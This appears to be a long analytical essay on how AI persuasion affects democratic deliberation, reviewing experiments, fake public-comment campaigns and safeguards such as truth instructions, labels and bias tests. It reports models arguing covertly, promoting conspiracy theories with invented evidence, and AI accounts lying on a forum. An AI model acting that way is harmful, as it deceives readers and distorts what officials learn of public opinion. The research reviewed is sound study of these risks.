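Whether an argument manipulates someone depends on the persuader and the reader, but its effect on public deliberation also depends on everyone else. For example, a thousand letters can overwhelm a council's consultation even if they are all honest, and a manipulative leaflet does the debate no harm if everybody throws it away.

### What theorists ask of deliberation

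The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas gave the best-known account of good public argument. The rules he set out in *Moral Consciousness and Communicative Action* (1983) allow anyone able to speak to take part, question any claim and introduce claims of their own, and forbid anyone to use pressure to stop them. What he called "the unforced force of the better argument" should then decide the outcome. Habermas also distinguished speech that aims at shared understanding from speech that aims at a result. A model instructed to be as persuasive as possible produces the second kind.

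The American political theorists Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson, in *Democracy and Disagreement* (1996), don't expect discussion to end moral conflict. They ask citizens to offer reasons that others who also want fair terms of cooperation could accept, and to defend their positions in the way that rejects as little as possible of what their opponents believe.

Both accounts imply that citizens should give reasons others can assess, give their opponents a hearing, and have a roughly equal voice. Moral matching can conflict with these standards when a campaign does it in private. Suppose the campaign to replace lead pipes sends a loyalty argument to some households and a purity argument to others. Each household can assess the argument it receives, but no household gets the whole case, and opponents can't answer arguments they haven't seen.

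A one-sided text doesn't necessarily make deliberation worse. Jane Mansbridge and her colleagues argued in 2012 that theorists should judge the whole system of debate rather than each contribution to it. A partisan speech can improve the system by raising a neglected point, provided somebody answers it. Showing that machine advocacy is harmful therefore requires evidence of its effect on the debate as a whole, not only of faults in individual texts.

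The argument that it harms deliberation by changing people's views has five premises:

1. Anyone can now produce morally framed advocacy for any position at almost no cost.
2. That advocacy reaches citizens or officials.
3. It changes their views, and the change lasts.
4. Rival advocates do not cancel it out.
5. A public influenced in this way deliberates worse.

### Cheap text and scarce attention

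The premise about cost is nearly true, with exceptions such as positions that a developer has trained its model not to defend.

But writing is only a small part of the cost of persuasion. The political scientist John Zaller divided persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and accepting it. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) considered both steps when comparing chatbots with ordinary campaigning in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, gives their estimate as $48 to $75 per persuaded voter for chatbots, including the cost of reaching people, and $100 for traditional methods. That saving of 25% to 52% is useful to a campaign but far smaller than the fall in the cost of writing the text.

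Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, argues that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them once they are listening. Tadepalli (2026) goes further in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, finding no sign that the persuasive power models show in experiments carries over outside them. His best evidence comes from a campaign in the 2026 US midterm elections that used chatbots to canvass voters by text message. Only 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied, and 10–20% of those who replied kept talking for an hour or more.

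A rough calculation shows how much a low reply rate matters. Suppose a campaign's chatbot did as well with everyone who replied as the models did in the contests with human experts, 12.9 points at first and 1.9 points after several months. The average shift among all the voters it targeted would then be:

- immediately: 0.017 × 12.9 ≈ 0.22 points
- months later: 0.017 × 1.9 ≈ 0.03 points

Tadepalli's evidence from election results is weaker. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, about 90% of it on the Republican side, and the Republicans lost heavily. Polls had also underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races, the opposite of what one would expect if late Republican messages had changed many minds. But nobody knows how the Republicans would have done without the advertisements. AI-generated advertisements are also very different from conversations,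 so their failure is weak evidence about chatbots.

He also points to foreign influence operations. OpenAI's first report on operations that used its models described five, none of which scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread. Some of the operators had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. But OpenAI could report only the operations it caught, and more successful ones might be harder to find.

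Tadepalli and Simon both attribute the gap to experimental conditions, in which people agree to give a chatbot their attention. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain makes a similar point about the 2025 election experiments, whose participants had volunteered and knew they were in a study. The researchers did not measure how anyone voted.

Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, agrees with the sceptics that real-world effects look small, and judges current AI to be between a median person and a median professional in overall persuasiveness. But Linch takes the covert experiment on r/changemyview seriously as evidence from outside the laboratory. The AI accounts there ranked around the 98th percentile of users at changing people's minds. Linch argues that the accounts' lies make the result more realistic, since real propagandists would lie too.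 That is fair, but it doesn't solve the problem of attention, because people post on that forum to invite arguments against their views.

*What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026), by the British government's AI Security Institute, lists recent uses of AI to influence people, including false identities for job applicants and recruitment by extremist groups. The institute adds that these examples don't show how effective such influence is. In *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, Linch (2026) thinks models could soon become more persuasive than the most persuasive people. If so, today's modest effects are a poor guide to future ones, although a more persuasive model would still need somebody to read its messages.

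The most promising reply is that chatbots already have people's attention. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that hundreds of millions of people talk to them every week, sometimes about politics. A company or government that controlled a popular chatbot would not need to find an audience.

### Covert and open persuasion

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested this possibility in everyday use. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third also used an ordinary chatbot, then had one conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to persuade them.

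Eight weeks of covert argument shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36. On a policy question with two possible answers, these shifts were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points. If the groups were equal in size, a simple comparison between two of them would have a margin of error of about 0.09 standard deviations before adjusting for people's earlier views. The covert effect is therefore hard to distinguish from zero, but clearly much smaller than the open one.

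The effect may be small because covert argument is weak, or because people seldom raised the policy and the chatbot had few chances to argue. The low figure is informative in either case, since anyone trying to influence the public through a chatbot in this way would face the same limit. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations make the effect of persuasion last or build up, and in this experiment eight weeks of covert persuasion had little cumulative effect.

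Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. But users can start one themselves, for example by asking how to vote on a ballot measure. They have then already given the chatbot their attention, and may get a one-sided answer. The danger depends on how often people ask such questions and how balanced the answers are, and the experiment wasn't designed to measure either.

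Small effects can also matter in a large population. One percentage point among ten million users is 100,000 people. Vargiu and Nai note that political advertising realistically shifts vote choices by less than one point, which can still decide a close race. Covert persuasion through a chatbot therefore looks more like an advertising campaign that its audience doesn't know about than like mind control. Because the influence is hidden, it would be objectionable even if it were no more effective than advertising.

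### Whether moral outlook itself shifts

A chatbot might also influence politics without mentioning a policy, by changing how people reason about right and wrong. To test this, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) built two versions of GPT-4o for *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, one whose answers consistently followed moral rules, such as never intentionally sacrificing an innocent person, and one whose answers favoured whatever had the best consequences overall.

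In the first experiment, 124 people judged 20 moral dilemmas on their own. A week later, they discussed the same dilemmas with one of the chatbots, chosen at random, and judged each one again. Two weeks after that, they judged them all once more without a chatbot.

In ten of the dilemmas, a harmful act does more good than harm, so rules and consequences point in different directions. In the other ten, the act does too little good to justify it on either approach. Lyu and colleagues used a method that the psychologists Paul Conway and Bertram Gawronski had adapted to moral dilemmas in 2013. Let *R*₁ be the share of acts a person rejects when the harm isn't worth it, and *R*₂ the share they reject when it is. Their inclinations towards judging by consequences (*U*) and by rules (*D*) are then:

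*U* = *R*₁ − *R*₂
*D* = *R*₂ / (1 − *U*)

If a person rejects nine of the ten acts that aren't worth the harm and five of the ten that are worth it, their *U* is 0.4 and their *D* is 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83. The two scores can change independently, so the researchers can tell whether somebody has become more concerned with rules or just less concerned with consequences.

Each chatbot strengthened the inclination it was built to express and left the other roughly unchanged. The table shows the gap between the two groups in standard deviations.

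| Inclination | Straight after the discussions | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Judging by rules | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| Judging by consequences | 0.98 | 0.73 |

These are large effects. The gap shrank by 41% for rules and by 26% for consequences in only two weeks, though Lyu and colleagues describe the fading as slight. They interpret the remaining gap as a sign that people had internalised the chatbots' arguments. But participants may have remembered their earlier answers, since the dilemmas were the same each time. New dilemmas at the end would have better tested whether their moral outlook had changed.

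The second experiment looked for effects on political views. After the dilemmas, 274 Americans rated 11 proposed policies, including abortion rights, gun restrictions, compulsory vaccination and government surveillance. A control group had judged the dilemmas without a chatbot. People who had talked to the rule-based chatbot put more weight on rules, which was associated with less support for the new policies, whether left-wing or right-wing. The consequence-based chatbot had no such effect. Lyu and colleagues suggest that people who think in terms of rules are more wary of doing something wrong than of failing to do good, and therefore prefer to keep existing policies.

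The evidence for this effect on policy support is weaker than the evidence that the chatbots changed people's answers to the dilemmas. The researchers randomly assigned the chatbots, but not how much weight each person put on rules. They estimated an indirect effect, which combines the chatbot's effect on that weight with the association between that weight and policy support. An indirect effect can be statistically significant even when average support hardly differs between the groups. The rule-based chatbot also made people less inclined to judge by consequences, which could itself have affected their support.

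Participants in the first experiment exchanged about 49 messages each with a chatbot that argued only from one moral theory. Few people use chatbots like this in everyday life. The results show that concentrated moral discussion can change moral judgments for at least two weeks. This is consistent with Velez and colleagues' experiment, in which open persuasion had a large effect and covert persuasion had a small one.

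### Rival campaigns and default settings

In an open contest, rival campaigns may cancel each other out. Suppose that campaign A reaches a share *r*(A) of the public and moves the people it reaches by *e*(A) points on average, and campaign B does the same in the opposite direction. If the effects simply add up, the net shift in average opinion is:

*r*(A) × *e*(A) − *r*(B) × *e*(B)

If two opposing campaigns each reach 2% of the public and move those people by 10 points, the two shifts of 0.2 points cancel. If one campaign's model is a fifth more persuasive than the other's, the net shift is only 0.04 points. In two survey experiments with 19,145 people, Chen and colleagues found that the models they tested outperformed standard campaign advertisements, and that Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least. But while campaigns reach so few people, such differences between models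 have little effect on public opinion.

A company that controls a popular chatbot could shift average opinion more than either campaign does, even if its effect on each person is only a tenth as large. If 30% of the public use the chatbot and a slant in its ordinary answers moves their opinions by one point, average opinion shifts by 0.3 points. Rival campaigns can still advertise elsewhere, but they can't add their own answer to the chatbot's reply.

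Hackenburg and colleagues also warn that persuasive AI could give power to the companies that supply it, even if everyone has equal access. A supplier could decide which positions its models will argue for. The researchers add that cheap persuasion could instead help small charities and activists compete with richer opponents. Both could happen at once. Many more groups could campaign, but all of them would depend on a few suppliers.

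A model's default answers can lean to one side without anyone intending it. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) summarises research in which most larger models leaned slightly to the left on average, though this varied by model and issue. It also describes evidence that people resist opposing views less when they come from a chatbot, because they see chatbots as less biased and less intent on persuading them. The conversations about feminism in *The AI's Poker Face* showed that such a lean can shift people's views even when the model isn't instructed to persuade.

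Competition between suppliers limits this danger, because users can switch and journalists can expose a model that leans heavily. But even if two chatbots with opposite leans cancelled out in national opinion, a person who used only one of them would still get only one side. Deliberation can therefore get worse while average opinion in the polls stays the same.

### Moral conviction and compromise

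Machine advocacy could also affect how far people see an issue in moral terms and how willing they are to compromise on it. Experiments by Kodapanakkal and colleagues, published in 2022, tested moral and nonmoral arguments about crime-fighting surveillance technology and hiring algorithms. The moral arguments made people less willing to compromise, including in a test of behaviour. The nonmoral arguments made people see the issue in less moral terms. Exploratory analyses suggested that anger and disgust contributed to the effect of the moral arguments, and thinking about financial cost to that of the nonmoral ones.

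In *No Compromise* (2017), the political scientist Timothy Ryan found that people who see an issue in moral terms are more likely to oppose compromises and to punish politicians who make them. They are even willing to give up material gains. A campaign that uses a moral frame may therefore win some support for its policy but make the details harder to agree on afterwards. If a nonmoral argument persuades just as well, a campaigner who hopes for a settlement has good reason to prefer it.

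The experiments concerned fairly new technologies, about which many people probably didn't have firm moral views. A moral argument about abortion may have less of this effect, because most people already see abortion as a moral issue. Some policies are also wrong enough to deserve firm opposition, so refusing to compromise isn't always a fault. Gutmann and Thompson ask only that people look for common ground where they can, but strong moral conviction may make them less willing to look.

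More recent experiments with language models don't show a general hardening of attitudes. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* tested personalised conversations in which models tried to strengthen or weaken people's views on issues such as housing and immigration. The conversations made people less confident in their views for up to 21 days, but there was no evidence that they could make people more confident. This is compatible with Kodapanakkal and colleagues' findings, because the conversations didn't specifically use moral frames, and people can be unsure about a policy and still see it as a moral matter.

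Less confidence could help deliberation if it makes people more willing to listen, or harm it if they stop defending well-supported views. In deliberation, people find out which reasons are bad by raising objections, and Tomaino found that they raise fewer against a chatbot. A citizen who simply gives way to a chatbot has changed their mind without testing its reasons.

More moderate views don't necessarily improve relations between opponents either. Argyle and colleagues found that GPT-4's arguments affected attitudes to policy more strongly and consistently than they affected democratic reciprocity, which is people's willingness to respect their political opponents and treat their views as legitimate.

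The comparison also depends on what machine advocacy replaces. Hackenburg and colleagues note that much of the political advocacy people already encounter is selective or misleading. A chatbot that argues for only one side but gives somebody a dozen relevant facts could leave them better informed than a campaign leaflet would.

### Letters that don't need to persuade

Machine-written text can damage deliberation even if it changes nobody's mind about a policy. Officials read public comments partly to learn how many people care about a decision, and why. If the comments don't come from the people whose names are on them, officials get a false picture of public opinion.

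Suppose a council receives 500 genuine letters about replacing its lead pipes, 300 in favour and 200 against. A campaign then adds 1,000 fake letters against. An official who counts all the letters will find 80% opposed, but the figure among the genuine letters is 40%. An official who notices the fraud and disregards all the letters will also disregard the 500 genuine ones.

Fake comments are older than language models. New York's attorney general reported in 2021 that nearly 18 million of more than 22 million comments on a 2017 federal proposal about internet regulation were fake. Large campaigns often repeat the same wording, which helps investigators find them. A language model can give every comment different wording and a different moral frame, so a single sender could look like a coalition of worried parents, loyal neighbours and taxpayers who want fair treatment.

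In 2020, the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner tested whether American state legislators would answer machine-written letters. According to Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*, student assistants wrote left-wing and right-wing letters on six issues, such as gun control and taxes. The researchers then trained GPT-3 on these letters and had it write more. The New Republic's *Here's What Happened When ChatGPT Wrote to Elected Politicians* reports a total of 32,000 emails, half of them written by GPT-3.

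Legislators answered 17.3% of the human-written emails and 15.4% of the machine-written ones, according to Gothamist's *Politicians can't tell the difference between AI chatbots and human constituents*. On three of the six issues, the response rates did not differ. The headline slightly overstates the result, because a two-point gap across so many emails is probably not due to chance. Some offices may have noticed something odd in the machine-written emails, or those emails may have been a little worse. But GPT-3, which wrote them, was a much weaker writer than current models, and most of its emails fared as well as human ones. A reply shows that an office thought an email worth answering, but not that the email influenced a vote.

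The best-documented real case comes from the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air quality for about 17 million people in Southern California. In June 2025, its board voted 7–5 against rules that would have encouraged a shift from gas heaters to electric heat pumps. The agency had received more than 20,000 comments opposing the rules. GovTech's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a reprinted Los Angeles Times report, says the agency's proposals usually attract only a handful of comments.

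The comments came through CiviClick, a company that advertises an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". Public affairs consultant Matt Klink had hired CiviClick. His firm's clients include the parent company of a large gas utility. CiviClick says it contacted more than half a million people, so 20,000 genuine responses would be a response rate of about 4%, which is possible.

Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that agency staff tried to check some of the comments by contacting 172 people whose names were on letters. Only five replied. Two confirmed their letters, and three knew nothing about them. With so few replies, the true share of unauthorised letters could be anywhere between about 15% and 95%. The people who replied may also differ from the 167 who didn't. The agency said it could not reach a firm conclusion about the whole batch.

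It is also unclear whether AI wrote the letters. CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, denied using AI in this campaign but confirmed that the company offers AI tools for personalising messages. Environmental groups doubt the denial and have asked for an investigation. Planning Magazine describes the emails as "ultimately swaying" the decision, and insiders told the Los Angeles Times that the emails had almost certainly influenced it. But the board was also under other pressure. A federal prosecutor had threatened to sue, almost 40 local governments opposed the rules according to Klink, and about 250 people attended the meeting to argue for or against them. The case is good evidence that officials couldn't tell whose views they were reading, but much weaker evidence that AI defeated the rules.

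Similar complaints have come from other places. In North Carolina, two county commissioners replied to emails supporting a gas pipeline and learned that the supposed senders had not written them. In the San Francisco Bay Area, comments against air-quality rules were submitted under the names of ten people who denied sending them. *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* (Green, 2026) reports that a group involved in that dispute claimed victory when regulators recommended delaying rules that would phase out gas water heaters and eventually affect 2.8 million homes. SEJ's *Ohio Grapples With Fake Comments On Clean Energy* (2026) reports that officials in several communities received seemingly fake comments against renewable energy. Most of these reports concern energy, so they can't show how common the problem is on other subjects.

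Real people can also overload an office with machine-written text. Ireland's Commissioner for Environmental Information, who hears appeals when public bodies refuse to release environmental information, stopped accepting appeals by email in 2026. TheStory.ie's *Commissioner for Environmental Information stops accepting appeals through email* (2026) quotes an official's warning that some appeals were so long that staff were "at risk of missing something or misinterpreting it". Another official said the office hadn't yet seen many such appeals but expected more. Colleagues worried the change would make it harder for some people to appeal. If offices respond to machine-written text by restricting how the public can contact them, they can also make contact harder for people who never used a language model.

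A machine-written letter can express a view the sender really holds, since people who write poorly or in a second language may use a model to put their views into words. In *Against Deliberation* (1997), the political theorist Lynn Sanders argued that the usual standards of public debate favour people who already speak in a calm and educated way. Language models could reduce that advantage. Klink similarly defended his campaign by saying that it had made it easy for residents to voice their concerns. That is a good defence of letters that residents read and approved, but it doesn't apply to the three people who had never heard of theirs.

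### Machines as mediators

The same technology can help opponents understand each other. A person who practises moral reframing honestly may come to find the other side's values more reasonable. A model could also explain to a conservative, in terms of loyalty or authority, why a liberal neighbour cares about a policy, without trying to change the conservative's mind.

In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a mediator called the Habermas Machine. Each member of a small group wrote an opinion on a question about British politics or society. A language model drafted several statements that the group might agree on, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. The system counted the predicted rankings as votes and selected the winning statement. Members then criticised the statement,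 and the system revised it in response.

In experiments with 5,734 participants, people preferred the machine's statements to those by human mediators 56% of the time and rated the machine's as clearer, more informative and less biased. Groups were less divided after the process, and the revised statements took account of dissenters' criticisms as well as the majority's view. The results held in a virtual citizens' assembly with a representative sample of the British public.

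The human mediators were other participants, not professionals, so the machine's narrow lead doesn't show that it could replace a trained mediator. The machine also couldn't check facts or keep a discussion on topic. More fundamentally, members wrote to the machine and not to each other. They could agree on a statement without having to answer an opponent, which Habermas himself probably wouldn't have considered deliberation.

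Like the most aggressive persuasion systems, the mediator generates several texts and uses a second model to predict which will be best received. The main difference is that a persuasion system is meant to find the text that will move a reader towards a conclusion chosen in advance, while the mediator is meant to find a statement that the whole group can support. Participants can also see the statement and reject it. But whoever runs such a mediator could favour one side in the drafts, and a group that trusted it might not notice.

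A model can also assist a conversation between two people without writing a shared statement. In a 2023 experiment, Argyle and colleagues paired 1,574 Americans who disagreed about gun control and had them chat online. In some pairs, GPT-3 suggested more polite or understanding ways for one person to phrase a message, and that person could ignore the suggestions. The partners of people who received suggestions rated the conversations as better and became more respectful of opponents, but views on gun policy didn't change. This is close to what Gutmann and Thompson hoped for, since people continued to disagree but did so more respectfully.

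Persuasion by AI might sometimes have similar benefits. Walter (2025), in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, reports two experiments with representative American samples, in which chatbots reduced polarisation over the war in Ukraine and immigration. In the first, polarisation fell by 20 percentage points, and the effect lasted a month. Walsh describes other experiments in which people who believed an opposing message came from AI were more willing to share it and to look for more information about the other side, and felt less hostile towards their opponents.

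These results may be compatible with the worry that people don't argue back against chatbots, because someone who feels no need to defend themselves may listen more openly but also examine what they hear less carefully. Less polarisation isn't always an improvement. If a chatbot persuades everyone to accept the same position, polarisation falls even if the position is wrong or nobody understands why others disagreed. A better test of understanding would be to have people write their opponents' case before and after using a chatbot, and have those opponents judge whether each version is fair.

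## Safeguards and how well they work

A persuasive text can contain false claims, hide its purpose or leave out opposing arguments. Developers and lawmakers have tried different remedies for these faults, and a remedy that works against false claims may do nothing about omitted arguments.

### Instructions to tell the truth

The simplest safeguard against false claims is to tell the model to state only what is true. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that tested this with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, rated their belief in it from 0 to 100, and then discussed it with a language model that the researchers had told to argue for or against the theory. About 91% of the theories were false, according to an automatic fact-check.

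The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards. Belief rose by 13.6 points when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against, a difference that chance could easily explain. The usual safeguards made little difference in the second experiment, where ordinary GPT-4o tried to promote the theory in 97% of the conversations that called for it. In both experiments, people thought the model gave stronger arguments and more new information when it was promoting a theory. In the first experiment, however, large changes in belief were more common when the model argued the true side. Of those who heard the case against a theory, 16% moved at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it.

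In the third experiment, the researchers told ordinary GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments.

| | Ordinary GPT-4o | With the truth instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Change in belief, arguing for the theory | +11.9 points | +4.6 points |
| Change in belief, arguing against it | −12.9 points | −11.0 points |
| False claims, arguing for the theory | 22.8% | 5.9% |
| False claims, arguing against it | 4.5% | 4.0% |

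The instruction removed almost two thirds of the false persuasion and had little effect on the true kind. Part of the reason is that the model did not promote the theory in 14.8% of the conversations where it was supposed to. It often began to list accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief in those conversations fell by 14.4 points. If *x* is the average change in the other conversations, then:

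0.852*x* − 0.148 × 14.4 = 4.55, so *x* ≈ 7.8

About 4 points of the total drop from 11.9 to 4.6 therefore came from weaker arguments, and about 3 came from the model changing sides. Costello and colleagues attribute the drop largely to the model changing sides, but these figures suggest that weaker arguments mattered at least as much.

The last experiment compared four newer models with their standard safeguards. This time the instructions explicitly allowed them to invent evidence.

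| Model told to promote the theory | Conversations where it tried | False claims | Change in belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 points |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 21.4% | 3.6% | −14.0 points |

GPT-5.2 argued against the theory in 62.5% of these conversations and refused in another 15.6%. A developer can evidently build this constraint into a capable model, though three of the four had not. Newer models have since come out, so the ranking may have changed. Of the three models that usually complied, Claude made the fewest false claims and persuaded the most, which is a reason to doubt that persuasion depends on false claims.

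Participants in this experiment also wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation. The case against a theory reduced the share who would publicly post in its favour by 23.9 percentage points. The case for it raised that share by 4 to 9 points with Claude, Grok and Gemini, but none of these increases was statistically significant. People may be more careful about what they repeat than about what they come to believe.

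Corrections also worked. After the conversations that promoted a theory, a model told participants that they had been misled and rebutted the false claims one by one. Belief fell by 19.2 points in the first experiment and 15.4 in the second, ending slightly below its level before the conversations. But the correction came immediately, from researchers who knew exactly what each person had read, and a voter who has talked to a campaign's chatbot will seldom get one like it.

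None of this does much about one-sided moral arguments. In the first three experiments, arguing for a conspiracy theory raised belief in it by 10.7, 11.5 and 5.1 points even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims. Costello and colleagues call this paltering, which means using true statements to create a false impression. The loyalty argument for replacing the lead pipes could pass the same accuracy test without mentioning the household filters.

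The truth instruction probably also worked better on this subject because most of the facts count against most conspiracy theories. In a dispute about pipes or carbon taxes, each side has plenty of true facts to use, so a model could follow the instruction and lose little of its persuasive power. An instruction to include the strongest objection would deal with omission more directly, but these experiments tested only an instruction to be accurate.

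### Telling the reader

Disclosure is meant to counter hidden influence. The most common proposal is a label identifying the text as machine-written, but the evidence indicates that such labels hardly change how persuasive the text is. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) reports a July 2024 experiment in which 1,601 Americans were given a GPT-4o message supporting one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers told some readers that an expert AI model had written the message, told others that a human policy expert had, and did not tell the rest who wrote it.

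The messages moved readers by 9.7 points on average. The AI label changed this by 0.1 points compared with no label (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 2.0). Nearly everybody who saw the AI label believed it, so disbelief doesn't explain why the label made so little difference. But older readers responded less to a message with the AI label than to one with the human label.

Labels work no better in conversation. In late July 2026, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr had 1,500 British adults each discuss one of 60 policies with a chatbot (*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, 2026). The chatbot had instructions to persuade them with facts and evidence while concealing that aim. One group saw no notice, another saw a prominent AI label, and a third saw the label plus a card quoting the chatbot's instructions.

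| Notice | Average shift |
|---|---|
| None | 12.6 points |
| AI label | 13.1 points |
| AI label and the chatbot's instructions | 6.3 points |

People learned nothing new from the label, since at least 98% of every group, including the one with no label, said they had talked to an AI. But those who had seen the instructions argued back more, found the chatbot colder and more manipulative, and wanted heavier penalties for the campaign. Tomaino found that people tend to argue less with chatbots than with other people, and this kind of notice seems to counteract that.

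However, the card revealed the chatbot's aim, its method and its instructions to hide the aim, and the experiment can't separate their effects. A campaign that hid nothing would have no such instructions to disclose, so its notice might reduce persuasion less. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also chose issues on which chatbots had already proved persuasive, and they warn that people may get used to such notices.

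A general warning can help too, even when it reveals nothing about the particular chatbot. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) told participants that a prompt can make a language model persuade or manipulate people, and that the model may emphasise one side of an issue. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, the warning reduced attitude change by an estimated 48% (interval 37% to 60%). It did not significantly reduce trust in AI. Also telling participants which side the chatbot would argue for made no detectable difference.

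The 48% estimate is less certain than its interval suggests. When Orchinik and Rand pooled the results in points instead of percentages, the warning reduced the shift by 2.1 points. The average shift without a warning was 8.4 points, so the reduction would be about a quarter. The two calculations weight the experiments differently, and attitudes moved by very different amounts on different issues. The warning clearly helped, but it may have reduced the shift by much less than half.

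A school or chatbot maker can give a general warning without a campaign's cooperation, whereas a dishonest campaign won't publish its instructions. Neither kind of notice has been shown to make people better judges of arguments. A reader who discounts everything a chatbot says will be misled less often, but will also benefit less often from its good arguments. Orchinik and Rand leave open how to make people more discerning instead of more sceptical in general.

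Moral matching needs a different notice, one telling readers that the argument was chosen to suit their values. Matz and colleagues tested disclosure with product advertisements, and matching kept most of its effect. In the political studies of labels and warnings described above, researchers did not tell participants that a message had been tailored to them, so we don't know whether "we chose this argument because you value loyalty" would put readers off or seem considerate.

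### Testing for balance

Developers also try to make their models serve opposing political sides equally well. In November 2025, Anthropic published an automated version of its "paired prompts" test, which gives a model the same request from opposing political perspectives. In an example from eWeek's *Anthropic*, the model has to argue that the Affordable Care Act strengthens healthcare, then that the law weakens it. Another model judges whether the two answers are equally detailed and engaged. The test also measures whether answers acknowledge opposing views and how often the tested model refuses.

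According to Fortune (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. The small gaps at the top mean little because the scores depend on the grader, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded all the answers, including its own. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes a check on 250 prompts with GPT-5 as the grader, where the results differed most for Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of answers as even-handed when one was polite and neutral but didn't do what the user asked. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no agreed way to define or measure political bias, according to Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025).

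Even with a perfect grader, the test would measure whether a model treats two sides alike, which is weak evidence that either answer is fair. Suppose a model writes an argument for replacing lead pipes that hides the cost, and an argument against it that hides the harm to children. If both are equally fluent and detailed, the pair is even-handed, but a resident who asks for only one argument will see only that side. Even-handedness therefore does more to keep the contest between campaigns fair than to protect individual readers.

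The test could also miss poor moral framing. A model might write a long, polite conservative argument that appeals to what liberals imagine conservatives value. Anthropic tries to train Claude to avoid this with the "Ideological Turing Test", in which a model must describe a political view so well that people who hold it would accept the description. A model grader can only predict whether they would, so people who hold the view would be the best graders.

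OpenAI's evaluation from a month earlier, *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), looks for slanted answers that nobody asked for. It starts from the principle that ChatGPT should be objective by default, with the user in control. One fault it measures is "asymmetric coverage", which MediaPost describes as emphasising one side where an answer should include several perspectives. Others include stating political opinions as the model's own and escalating the user's emotional language. Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025) reports that GPT-5 showed 30% less bias than earlier models.

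This comes closer to the danger of a popular chatbot with a slant, since most people who ask about a ballot measure aren't asking for advocacy. It doesn't protect people who receive an argument that someone else requested. In both cases, the company also designed the test that its own model did well on. Independent audits usefully complement such tests. *SpecEval* (2025) compared 16 models with their developers' published rules. GPT-4.1 scored 79% on average, but lower on some important rules, including the one on avoiding political manipulation.

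### What the companies allow

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how its models should behave, ranks instructions by authority. Some rules are fixed, while others are defaults that a developer or user can override. Political neutrality is largely a default, so a user who wants a one-sided essay can usually get one. In one of the fixed principles, OpenAI promises not to let anyone use its models for "targeted or scaled" manipulation or to erode participation in civic processes. The 2025 edition also had a rule on political manipulation, which permitted general persuasive political content but not content tailored to exploit the characteristics of a particular person or group.

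OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec in October 2026 around five values, one of which is human agency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes human agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new editions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the fixed principles unchanged and the document as a whole similar in practice.

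These principles seem to allow an essay that appeals to loyalty to argue for new pipes, but not a thousand messages fitted to secret profiles of individual residents. Ordinary moral matching lies somewhere in between, and whether it is acceptable depends on whether appealing to somebody's loyalty counts as exploiting it. Philosophers disagree about that too, so a model is unlikely to apply the rule consistently. The principles also did not stop researchers from running the chatbot in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, a version of GPT-5.6 that argued for the policies under instructions to conceal that it was trying to persuade.

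Usage policies apply to the customer rather than the model. According to ConductAtlas' *Prohibition on Electoral and Political Manipulation*, OpenAI's prohibition covers influence operations, political advertisements, propaganda and targeting strategies based on political ideology. Anthropic banned all campaign and lobbying content until September 2025, when it narrowed the ban to uses that deceive people, disrupt democratic processes or target voters. Fortune reports that Anthropic also instructs the model in its own Claude app to avoid unsolicited political opinions and persuasive rhetoric.

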